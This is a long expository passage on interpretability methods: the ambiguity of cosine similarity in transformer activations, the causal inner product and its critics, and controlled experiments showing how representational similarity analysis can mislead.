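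Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that multiplying all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix, and its keys by the inverse transpose, leaves every attention score unchanged. If we treat queries as the viewers and keys as the films in the example above, the cosine between two keys can change from 0 to 0.6 or −0.6 while the model behaves identically. They conclude that such a cosine is a property of one particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes.

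Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. In these models, a change to the queries and keys has to leave the attention scores unchanged at every relative position, which usually allows only rotating and rescaling each pair as a unit. The two axes in the example can still stretch separately if they belong to different pairs, but if they belong to the same pair, they have to stretch together and the cosine stays fixed.

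This matters for methods that rely on these cosines. KeyDiff saves memory on long inputs by deleting stored keys, and uses the cosines between keys to choose which ones. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could therefore lead it to delete different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice. They propose a measure that the rewriting cannot alter, the average squared change in attention score when one key replaces another:

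d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q · (k₁ − k₂))² over the queries q that occur

For instance, if all the queries lie along the first axis, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) always get the same score, so d is 0 even though the keys are at a right angle.

### What the residual stream allows

Changing the queries and keys in this way doesn't change the residual stream. The "test" directions in the first section came from the stream, so the result for queries and keys isn't evidence against them. But the stream can also be transformed in some ways without changing the model's outputs.

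Without normalisation, cosines in the stream would be as arbitrary as cosines between keys, because every component that writes to the stream could multiply its output by an invertible matrix A, and every component that reads from the stream could first undo this, without changing the model's output. In the usual design, the model normalises the stream before each layer reads it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which in effect divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. Stretching one axis would lengthen some activations more than others, so the model would divide them by different amounts, and no fixed adjustment to the weights could compensate. Rotations and reflections preserve every length, and scaling the whole stream by one factor cancels out in the division, but none of these changes affects cosines. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent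 Space*, also argue that RMSNorm and the additive stream make the usual origin and metric more than an arbitrary choice.

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. Adding the same number to every entry therefore has no effect on later layers, but it can greatly change cosines. For example, the vectors (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11), whose cosine is 0.987. Researchers can avoid this problem by subtracting each vector's average entry before comparing.

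Individual coordinates can also be rescaled right after each normalisation, where the model multiplies every coordinate by a learned number, the gain, before applying the next weight matrix. Doubling one gain and halving the weights that multiply that coordinate changes no output, but it does change the cosines between the vectors the gain has scaled. After the final normalisation, the next weight matrix is the unembedding. The rescaling fails there in models such as Gemma, which also use that matrix to look up their input vectors, because halving its entries would change those vectors too.

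| Vectors | Changes that leave all outputs the same | Cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations, reflections and one scale factor for the whole stream | Fixed |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | The same for centred vectors, and adding one number to all entries | Fixed only after centring each vector |
| Queries and keys with rotary embeddings | Rotating and rescaling each pair of coordinates | Not fixed |
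| Queries and keys without rotary embeddings | Any invertible linear change | Not fixed |
| Final vectors after the last gain | Rescaling each coordinate, if the unembedding is a separate matrix | Not fixed |

Under any invertible linear change, parallel vectors stay parallel, and any linear probe can be rewritten to give every input the same score as before. So the choice of inner product affects how close two vectors are, but not whether a linear probe can decode a property. Similarity measures that ignore all such changes can be useless on small samples. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Simon Kornblith and others that such a measure generally cannot distinguish two sets of activations when the network has at least as many dimensions as the researcher has inputs.

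Even where cosines are fixed, they may not reflect how much two vectors differ in their effect on later layers. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995, but a later layer with the weights (0, 100) turns them into 0 and 10. Two vectors separated by a large angle may also produce the same output.

### Probe weights and steering vectors

A steering vector and the weights of a linear probe are both lists of numbers with one entry per dimension, and researchers often call either one "the direction" for a concept. But a steering vector is a change in the activation, while a probe's weights are a rule for turning an activation into a score.

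The difference is like that between the list of quantities in a shopping basket and the list of prices per unit. If a shop switches from kilograms to grams for flour but still measures milk in litres, the quantity of flour is multiplied by 1,000 and its price per unit is divided by 1,000. The bill stays the same, but the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, changes.

Suppose a steering vector and a probe's weights are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 2 changes the steering vector to (2, 1), and the probe then needs the weights (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. Their dot product, which is how much adding the steering vector raises the probe's score, is still 2, but their cosine has fallen to 0.8.

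Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors holds under every invertible linear change of coordinates, except the rule that always gives zero. An inner product supplies such a rule, so taking the cosine between a probe and a steering vector means choosing an inner product. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the ordinary inner product is a reasonable choice because the permitted changes of coordinates don't affect it. Adding a probe's weights to activations also requires choosing a length. Yao and colleagues discuss one method that scales the probe's direction by how much activations normally vary along it. They also note that the best-known refusal experiments used the same vector both at its original length and as a direction only.

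Even with a fixed inner product, a good probe and a good steering vector for the same concept can point in very different directions. Suppose the average activations for test prompts and ordinary prompts differ by (3, 1), and the steering vector is this difference. Within each group, activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so both axes separate the groups equally well. The best linear probe divides each component of the difference by the variance along that axis, which gives (3/9, 1/1), or about (0.33, 1). The cosine between the probe and the steering vector is 0.6, even though both come from the same concept. A modest cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore doesn't show that they track different concepts.

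### The causal inner product

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial share of research assumes that concepts are linear in order to justify tools such as probes and steering vectors. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) instead tried to define what it means for concepts to be linear and to find a suitable inner product.

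They work at the last step of the model, where it has turned the text x into a final vector λ(x) and has an unembedding vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so the log odds of "queen" against "king" are

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

A difference between unembedding vectors therefore already works as a probe on λ(x). If the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to the one between "woman" and "man", and the same holds for similar pairs, gender has a direction u on the output side. A concept can also have a direction v on the input side, which steers the model when added to λ. For gender, v could be the difference in λ between "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

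The probabilities depend only on dot products between λ and γ. So, as with films and viewers, multiplying all the γ's by any invertible matrix and all the λ's by its inverse transpose leaves every probability the same. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect the usual inner product to be meaningful here, and that choosing another requires a further principle.

They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and the switch from English to French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English to French and English to Russian are not, because a word cannot switch to both. A causal inner product is one that puts separable concepts at right angles. If we write the inner product of a and b as aᵀMb, where M is a matrix, then for separable concepts W and Z

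u_Wᵀ M u_Z = 0

The vector M u_W therefore has a dot product of zero with the output direction of every concept separable from W. A steering vector for W must have this property because it should raise W without affecting those concepts. Park and colleagues prove that, given enough separable concepts, the steering direction v_W equals M u_W up to scale. They designed the inner product to guarantee both the right angles between separable concepts and a way to convert probes into steering vectors.

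To find M, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its score for one concept tells us nothing about its score for a separable one. For example, learning that the word is French doesn't help us guess its gender. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. If the scores along v_W and v_Z are uncorrelated, then v_Wᵀ C v_Z = 0, and substituting v = Mu gives

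u_Wᵀ M C M u_Z = 0

With M = C⁻¹, the product MCM is just C⁻¹, and this becomes the same as the first condition. Park and colleagues therefore use

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

M = C⁻¹ is one of many solutions. In 4,096 dimensions, the conditions leave 4,096 numbers free, one for the scale of each concept. Choosing M = C⁻¹ assumes that the scores for every concept vary equally across the vocabulary, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing one solution over another.

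Using C⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the vectors (rescaling the space until they vary equally in all directions) and then taking the ordinary dot product. This removes the problem in the film example. Suppose the unembedding vectors have variance 1 along both axes. Stretching the first axis by 2 makes the variances 4 and 1, so the causal inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is (2 × 2)/4 − 1 = 0, the same as for (1, 1) and (1, −1) before the stretch. The covariance changes along with the vectors, so no invertible linear change affects the result.

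Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts such as verb tense, gender and language. For every concept except "thing to part", word pairs left out when computing the concept's direction lined up with that direction far better than random pairs did. Most directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles under the new inner product. They also added the steering direction for gender to the model's activation after "Long live the". As they increased its strength, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

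These results concern the final layer and single-token words. Park and colleagues say that they don't address activations in intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for a "test" direction. There is also no obvious pair of words that differ only in whether someone is testing the model, as "king" and "queen" differ only in gender.

### Right angles that come from whitening

A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extended the theory to hierarchies and tested it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The extended theory predicts that moving from a general category, such as animal, to a narrower one, such as mammal, adds a component at a right angle to the general category's vector.

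Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replied that the same right angles also appear where they shouldn't. They ran the follow-up's code on emotion words, and the words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to those for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They found the same pattern in randomly made-up categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and even when they replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

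If a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular and equally long. Suppose they all have length 1, and let the average of any n of them represent a category. The squared length of this category average is 1/n, and so is its dot product with the average of any smaller group chosen from those n words. The difference between the two averages is therefore exactly perpendicular to the category average, whatever the words mean.

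Real models have far more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the word vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, as the first section explained. In Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, their cosine has a typical magnitude of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues say that a nearly right angle is informative only if its cosine is clearly closer to zero than that.

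Their plots, like the original one, are weak evidence for either side. A reader commented that mammal words help define both axes of the original plot, so they would appear in the expected corner whatever the model had learned, and that the same is true of the invented categories. This problem doesn't affect the mathematical argument.

The steering results don't fully answer the objection either. At the final layer, adding the gender direction v changes the log odds of "King" against "king" by v · (γ(King) − γ(king)). Since v = C⁻¹u, this change is the causal inner product of the gender direction with a difference in capitalisation. If whitening makes almost everything perpendicular, steering for gender will automatically leave those odds unchanged. The alignment of held-out word pairs is better evidence, because whitening alone gives no reason to expect "queen" minus "king" to point the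 same way as "woman" minus "man".

### A test in 17 models and a model built from word counts

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. They compared the standard method, which finds the rotation that best matches the two languages' vectors, with a version that whitens the vectors first and a control that whitens by the same amounts but along random axes. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat the standard method 50.3% of the time and the control beat it 51.0% of the time, so using the theory's axes made no measurable difference.

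However, this may not be a fair test of the theory. Park and colleagues whiten unembedding vectors with the inverse covariance. Because v = C⁻¹u, their theory requires the opposite transformation for vectors on the input side, such as activations. Acharya and colleagues used the rule for unembedding vectors, but most of the concept directions in their study come from activations. If the directions in this test also came from activations, the result is evidence against using the causal inner product in a way the theory doesn't support.

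Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better. Concept directions in activations lie mostly where the unembedding vectors vary little, and in 13 of the 17 models this was more pronounced than for random directions. Differences between unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern in the four models they checked. The formula v = C⁻¹u predicts a shift of this kind because it divides each component by the variance along its axis. They did not test whether the size of the shift matches the formula's prediction.

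Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, asked how much of the hierarchical pattern follows from which words appear near each other in text. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and found that words closer together in its hierarchy co-occur more often. In a model built from co-occurrence alone, they assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance in the hierarchy:

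similarity = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

Each step therefore reduces the similarity by about 71%. They proved that in such a model the main axes of variation first separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched this pattern much better than chance, with or without whitening. The model also reproduced the near-right angle between a category and the step to a narrower one.

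Nava and Wyart's shuffling test answers part of Golechha and colleagues' objection. If the pattern came only from whitening and high dimension, it would not depend on which vector belongs to which word, but the match dropped sharply when they shuffled the words. The near-right angles are less informative. As a control for the angles, Nava and Wyart swapped in unrelated parent categories, which would shift the angles even for perpendicular word vectors with no structure.

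Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but need not reflect a special mechanism for hierarchies. Their theory covers simple word embeddings, and they have not extended it to how transformers learn. The result gives more reason to ask Williams's question from the previous section, because vectors that match a hierarchy of animals may be matching how people write about animals.

### The defenders' best answer

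Defenders of the causal inner product can accept that near-right angles are easy to produce and look instead at the pairs that are not perpendicular. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took this approach because, they say, whitening in many dimensions can produce near-perpendicular directions. They studied 28 language contrasts, such as English to French, in three models, and report that the exceptions follow known relationships between languages. If whitening alone were responsible, we would not expect the exceptions to follow language families.

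I think this is the best reply to Golechha and colleagues, but the exceptions need controls as well.

The English-to-French and English-to-German directions are both computed by subtracting English word vectors, so their cosine would be about 0.5 even if all the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long. Only pairs of directions with no language in common avoid this. Related languages also share spellings and contexts, so word statistics of the kind that Nava and Wyart modelled could explain the remaining exceptions. In that case, the exceptions would show that the model had learned something about how languages are related, but not that it uses these angles.

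The training process might favour the ordinary inner product, even though the training objective doesn't single it out. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, studied a simplified model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word. They proved that on part of the prediction task, and from suitable starting values, gradient descent (the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error) aligns a concept's input and output directions. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the cosine between these two directions averaged at least 0.97. Directions for different concepts also tended to become nearly perpendicular without any whitening.

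Jiang and colleagues found the same tendency in LLaMA-2, but with lower cosines than in the simulations. The difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with related word directions than with unrelated ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions for right angles can fail in real models.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's geometry is a fact about that model, even if other weights would compute the same function. But they say that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from it has to show that the geometry stays the same across training runs with different random starting points, which researchers rarely do.

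## Experiments on similarity matrices where the truth is known

Researchers don't know in advance how a brain or a large language model works, so they usually can't check RSA results that suggest two such systems are alike. They can check RSA on small systems they build themselves. If two networks are known to rely on different features but their similarity matrices match, then inferring a shared mechanism from the match is a mistake. Experiments of this kind have also exposed the opposite mistake, where networks that do the same job look different under RSA.

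### Birds, bicycles and two known functions

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) begins with two systems simple enough to write as formulas. Every object is a point given by two numbers. One system sends each point into a space with infinitely many dimensions, where the similarity of two objects depends only on the straight-line distance between their original points. The other moves each point onto a circle, discarding its distance from the origin, so similarity depends only on the angle between the points, as with cosine similarity.

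Both systems received 100 objects, half of them birds and half bicycles, in clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart, and their cosine is 16/65, or about 0.25. Birds are therefore unlike bicycles by either measure, and the two similarity matrices were highly correlated. For dogs and aeroplanes, the clusters were centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. Only the distance-based system separates them, and the correlation between the matrices was low.

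The high score on birds and bicycles is a mimic effect, in which systems that process their inputs in very different ways have similar matrices. The drop on dogs and aeroplanes is a modulation effect, in which the match between the same two systems depends on which inputs the researcher chose. Both effects come from the data. Among the birds and bicycles, distance and angle happen to be correlated, so a matrix built from one looks like a matrix built from the other.

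### Networks that look only at a planted pixel

Two formulas on a plane might be a special case, so Dujmović and colleagues moved on to VGG-16, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs and ships. They trained one network normally and others on images with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. These other networks learned to use only the pixel. They classified images perfectly when it was there and did about as well as guessing when it wasn't, while the normal network did equally well either way.

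The RSA scores depended on the positions of the pixels. Dujmović and colleagues measured how far apart the ten categories were in the normal network's activations, then searched for ten pixel positions whose distances followed the same pattern, with a correlation above 0.9. So if the normal network placed dogs close to cats, the dog pixel would tend to be close to the cat pixel. On images with these pixels, the RSA score between the pixel network and the normal network approached the score between two normally trained networks. When the positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances, or reversed their pattern, the scores were much lower. All the scores were low when the test images didn't have the pixels.

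Moving the pixels changed the score. This should not have happened if the pixel networks had learned ordinary visual features and differed only in the final step, which turns activations into a category. Some ordinary features might still have survived, though, because the pixel networks started from weights trained on ordinary photographs.

The next experiment avoided that problem by training the networks from scratch. It compared them with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, made while the monkeys viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each image, placing the patches so that the distances between them followed the distances in the monkeys' recordings. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' cortex as well as a network trained on the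 ordinary images did. Other arrangements of the patches again scored significantly lower.

The monkeys had seen the images without patches, so the two systems did not receive quite the same input. In a real study, a confound would be in the pictures that both see. A bigger worry is that the researchers used the brain's distances to place the patches, whereas a real confound would have to line up with those distances on its own.

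To address this, in their last experiment they took 910 images of human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects, and placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of these categories. Pixels for living things were closer to each other than to pixels for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. On average over five such arrangements, networks that relied on these pixels matched human IT cortex as well as a normally trained network did. With random positions, the match was significantly worse.

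This makes the mimic effect much more plausible outside the laboratory, because many real features follow the same hierarchy, as Grujičić's example of shape and texture suggested. Dujmović and colleagues use the term "second-order confound" for a feature that can stand in for another in this way. Like an ordinary confound, such a feature indicates which category an image belongs to, but it also reflects how similar the categories are to each other.

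They go too far when they call the error "not just possible but also probable". They acknowledge that their simulations can't show whether such confounds explain any published match between a network and a brain, and they did not identify a confound that does. A shorter version from 2024, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that the confounds likely exist in the datasets researchers use. That is a reasonable guess about photographs, and would be about prompts too, since benchmark questions often share a layout.

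### Four neurons and an arbitrary offset

The opposite error can appear in a network of four neurons. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers a network whose inputs are arrows of length 1 that can point in any direction. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative. The four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the first can point at any angle φ, called the offset.

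| Arrow | Activations at φ = 0° | Activations at φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| Up | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Left | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Down | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

With an offset of 0, each of these arrows activates its own neuron, and the similarity between "right" and "up" is 0. With an offset of 45 degrees, both arrows activate the first neuron, and their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. In general, it is

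similarity of neighbouring arrows = sin φ × cos φ

All these activation vectors have length 1, so the similarities are also cosines. The angle between the same two activations can range from 60 to 90 degrees, depending on the offset.

Yet a linear readout recovers the arrow perfectly at every offset. The first neuron minus the third gives the arrow's component along the first preferred direction, and the second minus the fourth gives its component along the second. At an offset of 45 degrees, these components are 0.71 and −0.71 for "right". Adding 0.71 times the first preferred direction, (0.71, 0.71), to −0.71 times the second, (−0.71, 0.71), gives the original arrow, (1, 0). The two matrices correctly show that one network's activations keep the four directions separate while the other's blend them, but a later layer can recover the arrow equally well from either.

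Rotating the activations would leave every cosine unchanged, but turning the neurons' preferred directions is a different operation because each neuron is silent for half of the circle. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the matrix stays the same only if the change amounts to rotating or reflecting the activations. They also prove that performance stays the same on any task that treats all directions alike, as long as the readout turns with the neurons. If some directions are special, as upright is for most photographs, the offset can also affect performance.

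With these four arrows, the RSA score would hardly reveal the problem. At any offset strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, neighbouring arrows all have the same positive similarity and opposite arrows have a similarity of 0, so the similarity matrices of any two such networks correlate perfectly. The example gives reason for caution when interpreting individual similarities, but testing whether the problem also affects comparisons between networks requires richer inputs.

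Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. They did not set the offset, so it varied randomly between training runs. Among networks with 15 active neurons after training, the offset correlated strongly with the similarity between two views 25 degrees apart (0.76), but hardly at all with the reconstruction error (0.03). They also compared pairs of networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), another score for how well two similarity matrices match. CKA fell steadily as the difference between the two networks' offsets grew (correlation −0.91), so random variation in training strongly affected how similar two equally good networks appeared.

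More neurons can remove the problem. If n is a multiple of four and each neuron still responds to half of the circle, the similarity varies with the offset over a range of

(2/n) × tan(π/n)

The variation is 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and about 0.025 for 16. But it can stay large even with many neurons if each one responds to a narrower range of directions. Training can also undo the benefit of adding neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity left only four of the 15 active.

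The result depends on a symmetry that leaves both the inputs and the task unchanged. Rotation is one for arrows, but language has few obvious equivalents, so it is hard to say how much this affects language models. The matrices of three widely used image models also shifted when Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth rotated the images. They point out that this doesn't show that the shifted versions are equally good for the models' tasks, which probably don't treat every rotation alike.

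### When a similarity matrix does track the task

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly when the similarity matrices of a two-layer linear network reflect what the network computes. Such a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. As with the films and viewers in the previous section, multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse doesn't change the output.

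Suppose the task is to copy two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The simplest solution leaves the numbers unchanged in both layers, so the activations are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. Another solution adds the second number to the first in W₁ and subtracts it again in W₂. The output is still a perfect copy, but the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. This solution uses larger weights. Its squared weights add up to 6, compared with 4 for the simplest solution, which is the lowest possible total. Every network for this task with a total of 4 has a cosine of 0.

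Braun and colleagues prove that this holds generally for such networks. If the sum of the squared weights is as small as possible, the training data determine a unique similarity matrix. The same is true if the network instead minimises the squared activations plus the squared weights of the second layer. Without one of these conditions, almost any matrix is possible. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, they found a solution that gave correct outputs even though the items' activations formed the outline of an elephant.

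Steck and colleagues' result on recommendations was an early sign of this, since the penalty that made their cosines unique also applied to both sets of vectors separately. In the new analysis, the unique matrix also reflects the task. In the hierarchy example, minimising activations and second-layer weights gave a matrix in which items close together in the hierarchy were more similar. Minimising the weights of both layers gave a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. So if two networks compute the same function but minimise these different quantities, their similarity matrices don't match perfectly.

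Matching similarity matrices don't guarantee that two networks compute the same function either. If the networks share W₁ but differ in W₂, they have identical similarity matrices but produce different outputs. RSA on a layer can't detect differences that arise only after it.

A real network might end up with one of the economical solutions if it has to be robust to noise in its weights. Braun and colleagues show that this robustness requires such a solution, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. An error in the first layer's weights passes through W₂, so large weights there amplify it, and an error in the second layer's weights has a greater effect if the activations are large. The networks least affected by such errors are exactly those that minimise activations and second-layer weights together.

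They found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits. They altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. Its predictions on new images may have changed, so they also tried changes that preserve the output exactly. One such change is to add neurons that no later layer uses. If the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each gain an unused third number with the value 3, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.9. Adding such neurons also made the network's accuracy fall faster as noise in the weights increased.

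There is some reason for optimism, because penalties on large weights are common in training, and gradient descent may favour small weights even without them. But the proofs cover only exact minima in a two-layer linear network. Braun and colleagues conclude that researchers need to justify, in each case, treating similar matrices as evidence of similar function. Nobody can tell from a large language model's similarity matrix alone whether these conditions hold.

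### Features that matter equally but take up unequal space

Ordinary training also distorts similarity matrices more systematically. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones, with one output for each fact. The easy fact was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The networks learned to get both right every time on new lists.

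In the layer just before the output, however, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard feature for only around 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. Someone looking at this plot would conclude that the network did only the easy task.

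A toy example shows how this affects RSA. Each of the network's activations is a pair of numbers, 3 or −3 for the easy feature and 1 or −1 for the hard one, which gives four possible activations and six cosines between pairs of them. A later layer can read either feature from the sign of its number. The network's RSA score is 0.99 with a network that represents only the easy feature and −0.41 with one that represents only the hard feature, although it does both tasks. If both features had the same size, both scores would be 0.5.

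Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had already found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one. In the 2024 experiments, each network computed two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The main analysis used ordinary distance, which is sensitive to variance, but cosine distance gave similar results.

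The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two entries is 1 by checking "at least one, but not both", or by checking "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different activations. When they counted every pattern in the relevant entries as part of the hard feature and trained that feature first, the gap disappeared.

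Features present in only 10% of the training examples also took up less space than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, features the model had to output earlier tended to take up more space at the final layer. Networks don't always favour easy features. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and training with one common optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons) slightly favoured the hard feature.

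The easy feature really does account for more of the variance in the activations, so Lampinen and colleagues needed a much larger push to flip the network's answer about it than about the hard feature. Each push changed the answer to one question and left the other alone, so the network was using both features. The researchers accept that the difference in variance is real, but argue that it is still a bias because it misleads anyone who treats variance as a measure of importance.

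The same could happen with a "test" direction. The benchmark format that Devbunova's probe picked up is probably easier to detect than whether someone is testing the model, so even if a model represented both, its similarity matrix might mostly reflect format.

In the extreme case, these methods may be unable to detect a feature that a system uses. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the stored numbers look meaningless throughout to anyone without the key. Lampinen and colleagues use this example to show that computation doesn't require a readable format. They also note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar pressures may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

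### What RSA's defenders can answer

The most common defence is that RSA describes geometry, not mechanism. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen, two of its leading proponents, describe it as removing the details of which neuron does what and keeping the information a later decoder could use. Schütt and colleagues (2023) make this more precise in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. A linear decoder uses activations along one direction, whereas the full table of distances captures the information available along every direction, provided that researchers first rescale the data so that noise is equal in all directions.

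On this reading, the pixel networks don't count against RSA, because the matrix showed only that their activations separated living things from objects when the pixels were present. Dujmović and colleagues agree that RSA itself is sound and that the problem is what people infer from it. Under this defence, though, a matching geometry supports only a claim about what can be decoded from the activations for the inputs in the study, and doesn't show which property of those inputs a system responds to. Because of the modulation effect, even the claim that two systems have similar geometry is incomplete unless it names the inputs.

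Better statistics can deal with part of the modulation effect. Researchers often test whether a result would hold for other people but not whether it would hold for other images. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good on 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with a smaller sample of those stimuli. With 40 simulated people, tests that allowed only for differences between people wrongly showed one model to be better in up to 60% of cases. Adding people made this error more common because it increased confidence in a result that depended on the particular stimuli. Schütt and colleagues corrected this by resampling the stimuli as well as the people to see how much the scores varied, which kept false positives below the intended 5%.

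They also tested whether RSA could identify which layer of AlexNet, an early image network, had been used to generate artificial brain scans. The scans included realistic noise and differences between simulated people. A wrong layer significantly beat the true one in only 0.3% of simulations, which is good evidence that RSA can pick the true layer when it is among the candidates. But when the analysis made false assumptions about how a scanner averages over neurons, RSA systematically picked the wrong layer.

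None of this removes the mimic effect. If every image contains the telltale pixel, every resampled set of images does too, and the pixel network keeps its high score. Resampling tests whether a result extends to more stimuli of the same kind, so it can't reveal a confound that they all share. Schütt and colleagues warn against treating a significant match as support for a particular model, since even very different representations tend to correlate positively. They recommend comparing each model with rivals instead.

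Choosing stimuli that distinguish between the rival explanations is more effective. Removing the pixels from the test images was enough to reveal the pixel networks, and replacing the birds and bicycles with dogs and aeroplanes revealed the difference between distance and angle. Dujmović and colleagues recommend "controversial stimuli", other researchers' method of selecting inputs on which the candidate models make conflicting predictions. A researcher can also write down the matrix that each hypothesis predicts and see which fits best. For the shape and texture problem, one could use objects with the shape of one category and the texture of another. These methods work only for confounds that someone has thought of, and natural photographs and ordinary text have very many possible confounds.

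The natural remedy for Lampinen's problem is to rescale features before comparing. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) did this in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, using nine image networks of 8 to 201 layers and brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images. A network might have the right features in the wrong proportions, so they reweighted each network's features to fit the brain data, then tested it on images and people they hadn't used for fitting. Reweighting raised the share of explainable variance that the trained networks captured from about 21% to 48% on average.

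Reweighting would fix the toy example, where multiplying the hard feature by 3 makes the two features equal. But it also reduced the differences between the networks. Before the main reweighting, eight of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people differ from each other, and afterwards none did. Storrs and colleagues take this to mean that what the networks have in common matters more than how they differ. It could also mean that these 62 images don't reveal the differences. Their method first keeps only the 100 directions with the most variance in each layer, which could discard a weakly represented feature before reweighting can enlarge it. Reweighting also doesn't protect against the mimic effect, because the features of a network that uses a confound can be reweighted too.

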